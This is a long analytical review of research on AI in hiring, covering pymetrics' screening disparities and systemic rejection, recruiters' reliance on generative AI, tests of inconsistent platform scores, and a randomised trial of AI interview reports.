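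Mistaken guesses about gender probably don't explain the main pattern, which remained when Kaya and Bogers used only self-reported gender. But the study provides little evidence about people with names that are rare in Denmark, whom recruiters may also treat differently.

The records also end before anyone is hired. Recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times, and 71% of these contacts got no reply. Only 15% got a positive reply, so a balanced set of contacts could still produce an unbalanced set of applicants. Jobs with a higher ratio had very slightly more positive replies (r = 0.067), which suggests that contacting more women did not make candidates less interested. But a positive reply doesn't show that the candidate was suitable, so we can't tell from the records whether recruiters followed bad recommendations or overrode good ones.

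The best evidence comes from comparisons within the 37,070 jobs where recruiters consulted the list, because the choice of jobs can't affect those comparisons. Automatically contacting the top recommendations would have given a ratio of 0.71. The people recruiters picked from the list had a ratio of 0.79, and adding those they found themselves brought it to 0.85. This supports giving recruiters a way to search beyond the recommendations. To find out whether the recommendations improve that search, Jobindex would have to hide the list for a random sample of jobs.

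## One vendor's screening decisions across 156 employers

Recruiters at Jobindex could search for people the recommendations had missed. An employer with thousands of applications for one job rarely has time to do that, so a person may never read the applications that the software rates poorly. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to applicants when many employers buy screening software from the same vendor. The data come from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. They cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, mostly large ones, between December 2018 and December 2022. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could not edit or block the findings.

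### From games to a recommendation

An applicant plays 12 or 16 short games that pymetrics designed to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. The software turns how the applicant plays into numerical features. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. Someone who does badly in March is therefore assessed on the same results when they apply to a different employer in June.

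To build a model for a position, pymetrics needs at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role to play the games. It then trains the model to distinguish their results from those of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1. Applicants who score below 0.5 get the label "do not recommend", and those who score higher get "recommend".

The score measures how closely an applicant resembles people who already do the job. The employer is supposed to choose high performers for this comparison, but Bommasani and colleagues had no independent evidence that the scores predict good work.

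The researchers also applied the 0.5 cut to every position, on pymetrics's advice. Some employers saw results in other formats, such as red, yellow and green labels or five tiers. If the five tiers divided the score range evenly, the cut would split the middle tier, and some of the applicants the researchers count as rejected would have looked average to a recruiter.

### Who reads the applications below the cut

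The models did not recommend about 42% of applications. A position drew 2,404 applications on average, so a typical recruiter would have had roughly 1,400 recommended applicants and 1,000 others. A recruiter with that many recommended applicants has little reason to open the other applications. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat "do not recommend" as a rejection.

This assumption is plausible for the busiest positions, but the data don't show what recruiters did with the labels. The managers Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied sometimes hired red applicants while green ones were available.

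If the assumption is right, recruiters did not judge applicants below the cut. The employer relied on the software once, when deciding that recruiters would read only the recommended applications, and that decision settled about 1,000 cases per position.

Recruiters may look further down a ranking when there are fewer applicants. As evidence, Bommasani and colleagues cite *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025), but they misstate its finding as applicants in the lower half of a ranking making the shortlist in 18% to 31% of cases. In the experiment, 142 people from a crowdworking site chose one or three candidates from ranked lists of 10 or 20, and 18% to 31% of the candidates they chose came from the bottom half. If rank had no influence, that share would be 50%. When participants choose three people from a list of 20, these figures give a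 candidate in the bottom half an average chance of only 5% to 9% of being chosen.

The range also has little to do with the number of applicants. Participants made 18% of their choices from the bottom half of the list when candidates differed widely in quality, and 31% when they were similar. That share was 26% for lists of 10 and 23% for lists of 20, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling participants that an AI system had selected the people on the list made almost no difference either. The experiment shows that people look past the top of a short list, but it doesn't show how far a recruiter would get through 2,400 applications.

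### How pooling hides adverse impact

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers had also found no gap that called for scrutiny. US guidelines, however, concern whether an employer's procedure for a particular job disadvantages a group, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

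| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Group's applications going to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The researchers could test for adverse impact against Black applicants at only 772 of the 1,746 positions, because the others had too little information about race. The 10.6% is a share of those 772. Adverse impact by gender was much rarer, affecting women at 17 positions and men at one.

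Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, illustrates the effect of pooling results across jobs with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns cancel out in the average. But reversals that strong seem to have been rare at pymetrics. If they had been common, white applicants would have faced adverse impact at many positions, but they faced it at only four.

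Dilution probably matters more. Suppose ten positions each attract 100 Black and 100 white applicants. At nine of them, the software recommends 58 people from each group. At the tenth, it recommends 58 white applicants and 29 Black ones, an impact ratio of 0.5. The pooled rates are 55.1% for Black applicants and 58% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.95, which hides the disparity at the tenth position. Official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to call for this kind of pooling.

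Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions. They would have received 11,513 more recommendations, or about 29 more per 100 applications, if the software had recommended them at the same rate as the most successful group. At the positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants, the figure is 25 per 100.

Chance is unlikely to explain many of these results. Running hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, but the researchers used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%, or about four of the 82 positions. Without it, they would have counted 136 positions. Their method still has a weakness because it compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and the best result is partly luck. But if this had produced many false alarms, more of them should have appeared for white applicants, whose larger numbers make small gaps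 easier to detect.

The 82 affected positions received almost 490 applications each from Black applicants, roughly three times as many as the other positions tested. They may simply have been popular, but a gap is also more likely to reach statistical significance when more people apply, so similar gaps at less popular positions could have gone undetected.

Stanford HAI's summary misstates two of the findings. It says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact, but the correct figure is 31%; 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those positions. It also says that the tools "increase racial bias". To show that, the researchers would have needed to know how recruiters would have treated the same applicants without the software. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in *Q&A*, an interview by Smith (2026), that the paper contains no causal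 evidence.

Adverse impact at a position does not mean that the employer broke the law. The screening procedure may be related to the job, and US law may not apply to some of these positions. More than half of applicants gave no country, and the most common city in the data was London.

Data on race was missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because they could not count affected applicants who didn't report their race or run tests on positions where few applicants reported it. Their expectation seems right for the number of people affected. The effect on the 10.6% figure is harder to predict, because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, and those who allowed it may differ from those who refused.

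### Models that had passed a fairness test

pymetrics says it tested every model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it. In 2021, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, reported an audit of this process, which pymetrics funded and some of its staff co-wrote. They concluded that the software did what the company said. It searched for a set of game features that predicted well with little bias, and if no model met the standard, pymetrics deployed none.

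The test used a sample of more than 10,000 people from pymetrics's database, with equal numbers from each racial group, rather than the people who later applied. A bank's applicants for a trading job may play the games differently from the people in the database, and the differences between racial groups may not be the same among those applicants. A model can therefore pass the test and still produce an impact ratio of 0.6 when people apply.

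pymetrics knew of this risk. A white paper from pymetrics (2023) says that the company removes bias from each algorithm and then makes frequent checks on real applicants, because the applicant pool can change the results. The audit didn't cover these later checks. Given what Bommasani and colleagues found, either the checks missed large gaps at dozens of positions or pymetrics did not correct them in time to keep them out of the data.

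In the interview with Smith, Bana guesses that some of the behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game uses popping balloons to measure risk tolerance, and someone close to poverty may have good reason to be more cautious. She also suspects that the employees used as examples were not very diverse. The researchers tested neither explanation.

As far as press coverage shows, pymetrics has not publicly responded to the findings. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment. The radio programme Marketplace could not reach pymetrics. The data agreement gave pymetrics 30 days to review the paper and the right to have any corrective steps described in it, but the paper describes none.

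### Failing at every position

Bommasani and colleagues were originally interested in algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. They feared it would lead to systemic rejection, in which a person is turned down for every position they apply to.

This is automatic when two companies use the same model, because an applicant to both gets the same score twice and so has no real second chance. Different companies shared 42 of the models, but very few people applied to both companies in such a pair. Most of the evidence therefore concerns different models that used the same games and often the same stored results.

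To judge whether systemic rejection is unusually common, the researchers calculated how often it would happen if each result were independent of the others. The chance of failing everywhere is then the product of the chances of failing at each position. At an average failure rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who apply to four positions would fail at all of them (0.418⁴), but 10% did. For ten positions, the same rough calculation gives less than 0.02%, but 4% did. The paper's baseline uses each position's failure rate instead of the average, and the observed rates exceed that baseline too for every number of applications.

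The 4% figure has received the most attention, but it represents only about 20 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it covers 35,712 people, about 3,600 of whom failed everywhere. About 84% of applicants applied to only one position in the data, so they can't contribute to the comparison. The records also leave out every job that pymetrics did not screen for, so a person who failed at every position in the data may have found work with another employer.

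To find out whether these people could have succeeded by applying more widely, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Because an algorithm gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, this could show how people would have done at jobs they never applied for. Pymetrics obtained results for 939 of the applicants, and each was recommended by at least 52 models, or about 11%.

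Nobody applies for 495 jobs, so the researchers limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model the person had actually faced. This left an average of 145 models per person. They drew positions at random from this set and increased the number until fewer than one person in 1,000 failed at all of them. That took 25 applications, compared with 10 if the outcomes were independent. The exact number depends on a few unlucky people, since one in 1,000 is less than one person in a sample of 939.

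The figure of 25 applications is also an average, so some applicants need more. Someone whom only 11% of models would recommend, applying to 25 positions drawn at random from all the models, has about a 6% chance of being recommended for none of them. That person would need 63 applications to reduce the risk to 0.1%. Even then, a single recommendation would only add them to the hundreds of applicants whose applications a recruiter might read.

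### Shared models or lasting differences between applicants

Real applicants' results at different employers are unlikely to be independent, because some people are stronger candidates wherever they apply. Suppose employers share no software and each assesses people in its own way. Half of all applicants are strong and fail 17% of the time, while the other half are weaker and fail 67% of the time. The average failure rate is 42%, as it was at pymetrics. Among people who apply to four positions, about 20% of the weaker group fail at all of them (0.67⁴), and almost none of the stronger group do. Overall, 10% of these applicants fail everywhere, the same rate as in the pymetrics data.

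So the excess over independence doesn't prove that shared software caused it. The models may have repeated a correct result if the games measure something that matters in most jobs, but they repeated a mistake if the games don't. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell which, because they had no measure of applicants' quality.

To support their baseline, the researchers use data from an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Systemic rejection in that data was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. For example, 58.2% of the fictitious people with two applications heard from neither employer, compared with a predicted 57.7%. The researchers infer that the excess systemic rejection at pymetrics may be distinctive to having one vendor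 assess everyone, and Stanford HAI takes it as a sign that market concentration matters.

The comparison can't support that conclusion, because Kline's team built the résumés to be equally appealing, so no fictitious person was consistently a better candidate than another. Without the lasting differences that would lead employers to agree about real people, the results would probably have looked close to independent whether or not the companies shared software. The researchers also had to decide afterwards which résumés belonged to the same "person", by matching details such as name, race, gender and club memberships.

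Research on language models has had the same problem. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined evidence that 72 models agreed more often than expected on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. After they accounted for differences in question difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Applicants screened by pymetrics are like the questions in that study, because some applicants are easier than others for any assessor to accept.

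Allowing for difficulty can also hide a real monoculture. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 40 models of one type and estimated difficulty from those models alone. Whenever the models all made the same mistake, the calculation treated the question as hard, so the models appeared independent. Their similarity became visible only after the researchers added models of other types. By the same logic, more data from pymetrics wouldn't show whether there is a monoculture, and researchers would need other vendors, or people, to assess the same applicants.

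Earlier work by an overlapping team suggests that both explanations are partly right. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared medical cases that two dermatologists had both judged correctly, both judged wrongly, or disagreed about. The doctors' errors partly predicted how the models performed as a group, so hard cases explained some but not all of the shared failures.

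### Whether a shared algorithm leaves more people without work

Even if shared software does cause systemic rejection, it may not increase the number of people without a job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, imagine firms that hire in turn, each taking the best remaining candidate. If two firms rank three candidates the same way, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and one person is left without a job. If the firms rank the candidates differently, one person is still left without a job, though perhaps a different one.

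This argument is sound about total employment, and it also applies to pymetrics, since recommending more people doesn't create more vacancies. But it matters who misses out and for how long. If the same people fail repeatedly, they may face long unemployment, which harms health and makes the next employer less likely to interview them. Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers on the pymetrics study, has argued elsewhere that they could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would shut fewer people out. She favours each firm adding some randomness to its screening. Hedden and Raghavan reply that having a person read your application is worth little if you still don't get the job.

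They also doubt that a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole racial group. Whether it is depends on how biased the available algorithms are, and a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find. The pymetrics data partly support the point about finding discrimination, since one vendor's records let researchers test hundreds of positions at once, but the researchers had those records only because the vendor agreed to share them.

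Sharing an algorithm can also hurt employers. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises a mathematical result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that firms that share an algorithm can make weaker hires than firms that each use their own, less accurate method. When methods differ, one firm can hire a good candidate whom another missed. In a later model, also summarised there, a shared algorithm can leave firms worse off while applicants gain on average.

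Bana advises employers to let a random group of applicants through the first stage regardless of their scores and see how they do. Unlike Cowgill's experiment, this would include people the algorithm had rejected, so it would show an employer how many good candidates are among the 1,000 applications that nobody reads.

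## Generative AI in the recruiter's daily work

Recruiters also use generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request, for work that doesn't seem to involve judging applicants, such as drafting a job description or summarising an interview. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States about this work. Most felt that they made the hiring decisions themselves, but many based those decisions on AI-written text that they had barely checked.

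### Who took part

The researchers, from New York University, messaged 560 people on LinkedIn who worked in recruitment or helped run a small business, and who reported using generative AI in hiring. Of these, 41 were interested and 19 (3.4%) took part. The other three participants were an acquaintance and two people found through referrals. The interviews took place between September and December 2025 and lasted about an hour. To help participants remember accurately, the researchers asked them to go back over their most recent hire.

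A sample like this can show how recruiters use the tools but not how common each use is. It leaves out recruiters who avoid generative AI, and the few who agreed to talk may have had stronger views than those who didn't reply. The researchers also relied on participants' own accounts, without watching them work or comparing an AI summary with the recording, and three participants withheld details because of company policy. People who believe they ought to check AI output may exaggerate how often they do, so admissions of not checking are probably more reliable than claims of control.

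Fourteen of the 22 listed ChatGPT among their tools. A recruiter who asks a general chatbot to rate résumés has in effect made a new hiring tool, and probably nobody has tested it for adverse impact.

### From the job description to the interview summary

One director of recruitment described using AI to find patterns among the people his company had been talking to. The AI built an "ideal profile" from those patterns, then a job description and an interview plan. If most of those people happened to come from large firms, the description might ask for large-firm experience. Candidates without it might then not apply, and the recruiter would have excluded them unintentionally.

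In a field experiment, Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, randomly offered some employers on an online job site a first draft of their job post, which GPT-3.5 wrote from two sentences the employer supplied. About 75% of employers offered the tool used it, and most of them left the draft unedited, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. The drafts were vaguer than posts employers wrote themselves and tended to ask for general experience instead of named skills.

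Posts written with AI were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, but this may be due more to extra posts than to vague wording. The tool made employers 19% more likely to post a job, and some of the extra posts came from employers with little intention of hiring. If 100 posts become 119 and each is 15% less likely to lead to a hire, the number of hires hardly changes (119 × 0.85 = 101), so the extra posts alone could explain the lower hiring rate per post. The experiment took place in mid-2023, and newer models may write more specific drafts.

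A faulty rubric can do more direct harm, because interviewers score every candidate against it. Another director, with 27 years' experience, told Surati and colleagues that his team has Google's Gemini transcribe its conversation with the hiring manager and pick out the themes. The team then uses AI to write the interview questions and the rubric. Once, the team used a rubric without reviewing it, and the seventh item didn't belong. Staff had not asked candidates about it, and the mistake distorted the rankings.

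Suppose interviewers score candidates on seven items, each out of five, but only six of the items matter. One candidate scores 24 on those six and another scores 22. If the first gets 1 on the seventh item and the second gets 4, the weaker candidate wins by 26 to 25. The AI has not recommended anyone, and a hiring manager who sees only the totals has no reason to suspect an error. The director's account is the clearest case of automation bias in the interviews.

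A senior recruiter screened applicants with an AI agent that approved about 15% of them, whom she could "almost blindly" move on to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it. She did set the criteria, but she couldn't know from that alone whether the bot applied them correctly. An interview may expose a weak candidate among the 15%, but she didn't mention anyone reviewing the other 85%.

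AI summaries of interviews affect what the hiring manager learns about a candidate. One recruiter had an AI note-taker summarise each candidate's answers and passed the summary on. He said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to review the full transcript. The senior recruiter asked her bot to summarise particular topics, such as a candidate's experience with large corporate clients, and copied the result into the scorecard. If the candidate said something impressive about another topic, the hiring manager might never find out.

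Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring. The phrase fits rubrics and summaries better than screening, because recruiters knew that software was filtering people and regarded this as low-level work. The interviews can't show how many people gained or lost a job because of the AI. Recruiters who take notes by hand also leave things out, and nobody compared the AI's summaries with the ones the same recruiters would have written.

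Some participants kept AI out of certain stages of hiring. One didn't trust it for screening at all, and another didn't want it used in interviews. A chief executive said that ChatGPT had corrected her bias. She had been reluctant to hire an applicant because a member of her team already knew the person, but ChatGPT put the applicant on its shortlist. She hired the applicant after seeing strong results on a take-home assessment.

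### How an applicant's name can change a summary

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested AI summaries of résumés. Four language models wrote nearly a million summaries of invented applicants, with versions that differed only in the applicant's name. Three sentences of each summary covered the facts, and a fourth assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The factual sentences stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the assessment occasionally changed a good deal, especially with the three open-source models. In one case, a model credited an applicant for a chief executive's job with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but with "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" under a Black man's.

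Two models then scored the applicants out of ten. When the models scored only the assessment, changing the name moved an applicant's score by two points or more in 14% of cases with one model and 21% with the other. The figures were 5% and 8% when they scored the original résumé, and 6% and 8% when they scored the whole summary. A hiring manager who reads the whole summary may therefore be little worse off in most cases than one who reads the résumé. But in the tenth of cases where the assessment's wording varied most, large differences were about twice as common with the whole summary as with the résumé.

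The assessments did not consistently favour any group, so an impact ratio would not reveal the problem. Nghiem and colleagues did not include human readers in their study, so they can't say whether a hiring manager would react to these differences in wording.

### Pressure to use AI, and loss of skill

Recruiters did not always choose these tools freely. One said that using AI to be more productive would be a corporate goal for the following year, and that all staff had been told to look for ways to use it more. A director thought any company that didn't use AI was "gonna die". Pressure also came from colleagues. The chief executive said she had questioned whether the team needed a ChatGPT account, but a co-worker kept asking when it would be ready.

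Surati and colleagues conclude that recruiters are losing skills and that junior staff are worst affected. A recruiter in her first year feared being unable to do her job without ChatGPT and was trying to rely on it less. When the researchers asked which tasks should not go to AI, she couldn't think of any. Another recruiter used ChatGPT to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand. She said she was "just reading from a prompter" and would learn far more from proper training.

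These accounts show dependence and worry, but they don't measure a loss of skill. Someone in her first year may never have learned to write screening questions unaided, so her employer would need to teach her the skill rather than help her regain it. The researchers also asked participants directly whether they had lost skills by relying on AI, which may have prompted some of the answers. Only two of the 16 participants who reported their years of experience had fewer than four, so the study offers little basis for comparing junior and senior staff.

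Some participants had learned from AI. One could now write a spreadsheet formula that ChatGPT had taught her. The recruiter who read from a prompter also used AI to explain unfamiliar technologies in plain language, which helped her talk to candidates. Another participant thought that newcomers might take fewer notes but have "an entirely new book of skills".

### Applications that look too good

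Applicants use generative AI too, and many participants no longer trusted polished applications. One had started investigating anyone who looked perfect on paper, because an applicant can ask AI to rewrite a résumé to fit the advertisement. Another treated words in bold type as a "yellow flag". Some relied instead on "gut instinct", "vibe checks" and their sense of whether a person would fit the company's culture. One of them acknowledged that this left a lot of room for bias.

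Recruiters have little reason to be confident that they can tell when an applicant has used AI. In *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), a survey of educators and hiring professionals, only 27% of the hiring professionals were confident that their practices could identify genuine skill. A recruiter who treats bold type as a sign of AI and rejects applicants for it will also reject some who wrote every word themselves.

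There is better evidence that a well-tailored application now reveals less about the applicant. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for short-term work, before and after the site introduced a cover-letter writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who tailored their own letters got less credit for it. Employers relied more on applicants' past work on the site, which is harder to fake than a letter, but this puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of people hired.

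The greater harm may be that able workers lose work to less able ones. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulated market is an extreme case, since the employers Cui and colleagues studied still gave tailored letters some weight when deciding whom to contact.

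Recruiters may not have to abandon written applications altogether. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved applicants' cover letters but did not get them more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that matter less. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more.

### How much time AI saves

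Participants disagreed about how much time the tools saved. One director put the saving at "60% of your day", while the first-year recruiter said that writing a detailed prompt could take longer than doing the task herself. Another participant said AI helped a little from day to day, but nobody's placements had "gone through the roof". Others spent time checking whether applicants were real people. These accounts are compatible, because AI can make each task faster while applicants' use of it creates more tasks, which can cancel out the time saved.

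Surati and colleagues suggest that employers are ending up with worse hires and higher turnover, but the evidence they quote on turnover comes from a single recruiter. SHRM's *Recruitment Is Broken* reports that the average cost and time per hire rose over three years in which the use of generative AI grew, but many other things could have caused the increases.

### Identical CVs, different scores

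The interviews describe how recruiters use AI output but don't test its quality. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The campaign group ran the tests in January and February using free trials.

Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes a test in which two staff members acted as applicants, one for a legal officer's job and the other for a technologist's, using the group's own past advertisements. The group created ten identical listings for each job and sent the applicant's CV once to each. It also sent ten copies to a single listing. It then repeated the test with CVs that ChatGPT had written from the advertisement and a list of the applicant's previous jobs.

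On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10 across the identical listings, and the technologist's between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications a 28% match. Ten random scores typically span about three standard deviations, so the legal officer's scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.56, or 5.6 points on a 100-point scale. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of general chatbots, found standard deviations of 1.3 to 4.0 points for ChatGPT and Claude.

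The effect on an applicant depends on the cut-off. Privacy International later set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the ten identical legal officers had scored below 6, so the scores varied enough to determine who got an interview. But the platform did not apply the rule reliably. It left both of them unsorted, along with a third who had scored 7, and it rejected only two of the ten technologists, although all ten had scored below 6.

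A recruiter wouldn't normally notice this variation, because an applicant applies once and gets one score. An employer could look for it by scoring each CV several times. If the random errors are independent, averaging four scores would halve the spread of those errors. A repeat run can also reveal some sensitivity to names. Nghiem and colleagues found that producing a summary twice under the same name would flag about three-quarters of the cases where changing the name made a large difference.

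Talenteria's automated interviewer was inconsistent too. The legal officer gave the same scripted answers in each session and scored between 4.9 and 6.0. But the software generated different follow-up questions across sessions and sometimes repeated one, so some of the variation may come from the interviews rather than the scoring.

### CVs written by ChatGPT

The ChatGPT versions scored higher on both platforms. On Talenteria, the technologist's version scored at least 4.4 every time, while the applicant's own CV never scored above 3.3. On Manatal, this ChatGPT version scored between 55% and 78%, compared with the usual 28%, even though ChatGPT had left a placeholder where the degree should have been.

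The applicants' own CVs listed only education and work experience, whereas ChatGPT could draw on the whole advertisement, so a person who tailored a CV by hand might have gained just as much. Talenteria (2026) replied that it doesn't intentionally favour AI-written CVs, but that a closely tailored CV may score higher because it contains more matching terms. This is plausible, but it won't reassure an employer that wants to know whether the applicant has a degree. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models favour résumés written by the same model, an effect that Privacy International's tests can't separate from keyword matching.

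### The explanation beside the score

Both platforms gave the recruiter a short written explanation of the score. On Talenteria, one explanation for a score of 7 noted that the candidate had less than three years of relevant legal experience, when a higher score required seven years. Manatal's explanations listed requirements the candidate met or lacked. The wording varied between identical applications, and neither platform showed how it turned these assessments into a number. A recruiter could check the candidate's years of experience against the CV but could not tell why the score was 7 rather than 5.

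Privacy International also added a requirement on Manatal for at least one of the six official UN languages. The legal officer's match rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. The increase may have been correct, since English is one of the six and the CV was presumably in English. But Manatal gave no reason for it, so a recruiter would have to guess.

Privacy International set up a knockout question in Talenteria that asked which programming languages applicants knew, and entered five languages as the expected answer. An answer that included three of the five, along with several others, received one star out of four and the label "No match". Talenteria says that the feature is meant for strict requirements and that few customers use it. Privacy International found no such guidance on the setup page.

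During the trial, a recruiter could override a low score by moving the candidate to another folder, but could not change the score itself. A colleague who took over later might see the low score and assume the candidate had been accepted by mistake. Talenteria says recruiters can now replace the score with their own. It has also moved from GPT-4-generation to GPT-5-generation models and now scores candidates on more specific requirements from each job description. The results may therefore not describe its current product. Manatal did not respond.

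Talenteria accepts that its scores may vary somewhat, but points out that qualified people also weigh the same CV differently. Privacy International replies that people can at least explain their reasoning. The group would have needed several recruiters to score the same CVs to find out whether Talenteria's scores are more consistent than theirs.

These tests can't show how often an unstable score changes who gets an interview, because no recruiter in them chose between real applicants. Measuring that would take a randomised comparison like the one by Aka and colleagues.

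## A trial that varied what recruiters could see

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform whose software interviews applicants. The experiments were meant to measure how an AI assessment changes recruiters' choices among real applicants. One varied only whether recruiters saw a report on the AI interview, while the other added the AI interview to a whole hiring pipeline. The report experiment, added in a 2026 revision of the paper, is the more informative of the two.

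### Showing or hiding one report

For the report experiment, micro1 advertised four technical jobs on LinkedIn: front-end engineer, quality assurance engineer, data engineer and machine learning engineer. It invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. During the 30- to 40-minute interview, the software asks about each skill the job needs, adapts its follow-up questions to the answers and sets a short coding task. It then writes a report that rates each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior". The report also gives an overall score, an estimate of whether the applicant cheated, and a link to the video and transcript.

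For each job, the researchers randomly divided the people who had completed the interview into two groups. Recruiters for one group saw each applicant's résumé and an automated score of how well its keywords matched the job. Recruiters for the other group also saw the report. No recruiter worked with both groups. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without seeing the reports or knowing which group anyone came from.

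Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed this final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5, so the plausible range is about 1 to 34 points. The published rates are consistent with 29 passes among 63 candidates and 22 among 77. In these rates, the 32 people who missed the final interview count as failures, but leaving them out gives a similar difference of 20.4 points.

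Everyone in the experiment had finished the AI interview before the random split, so the result can't be due to one group being more willing to talk to software or more practiced at answering technical questions. The result also applies only to people who will complete such an interview, about a quarter of applicants.

### How the report changed the shortlists

Recruiters relied on the report. When they could see it, they shortlisted candidates whose résumé scores were 5.55 points lower on average, but who were 25 percentage points more likely to be rated at least Mid-level on every skill. Without the report, 23% of shortlisted candidates met that standard.

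The résumé score did little to separate the best applicants. Candidates shortlisted without the report had an average résumé score of 92, and nobody scored above 96.5. Applicants can also easily add keywords to their résumés. In the pipeline experiment, about 21% of the people who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill for which the software rated them Not Familiar.

The ratings seem to account for most of the improvement, but perhaps not all. Excluding four candidates with the maximum résumé score, 62% of those shortlisted with the report had at least Mid-level ratings on three technical skills, against 32% of those shortlisted without it. The hiring manager passed about 54% of these highly rated candidates in both groups. The overall pass rate without the report was 29%, so the lower-rated candidates in that group must have passed about 17% of the time. Replacing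 30% of a shortlist with people who pass 54% of the time instead of 17% adds about 11 points to the pass rate. The other six or so points could come from something else in the report, differences between recruiters, or luck.

By the same rough calculation, recruiters might have done better still by following the ratings more closely, since 46% of the candidates they shortlisted passed, compared with 54% of the highly rated candidates. But the highly rated applicants they left out may have been weaker in other ways. Aka and colleagues had no group in which the software alone drew up the shortlist, so they can't say whether the recruiters improved on its ratings.

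The revision also gives a larger estimate, 28.7 points, which adjusts for candidates' résumé scores and other characteristics. The report led recruiters to accept people with lower résumé scores, so comparing only candidates with similar scores removes part of its effect. The 17.5-point estimate is therefore more relevant to an employer deciding whether to show recruiters the report.

Even that number measures the report's effect only on recruiters who already had a résumé score. Recruiters with neither tool might have read résumés more closely and chosen better, leaving the report less to add, or they might have chosen worse. The recruiters without the report seem to have relied heavily on the keyword match, since many of their finalists scored near the top. Some of the report's benefit may therefore have come from reducing recruiters' reliance on a poorer tool.

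Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) report in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* that evaluators rated women applying for technology jobs lower than men, and that showing evaluators the applicants' AI scores closed the gap.

### Better choices with little checking

Recruiters on the platform rarely opened the link to the video and transcript. They mostly accepted the ratings without checking them, and their shortlists still improved. A lack of checking therefore does not by itself establish automation bias.

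Some evidence suggests that checking the software's ratings would have found few errors about whether a candidate had a skill at all. A senior developer with no connection to micro1 reviewed 60 transcripts from the pipeline experiment and judged whether each candidate had shown any skill in React, JavaScript and CSS, three technologies used to build websites. The developer agreed with the software on 173 of 180 judgements. In the other seven, the software had credited a skill that the developer didn't see. But this test counted Junior, Mid-level and Senior ratings all simply as having the skill. Recruiters seem to have cared most about whether someone reached Mid-level, and nobody tested how accurate the software was about that.

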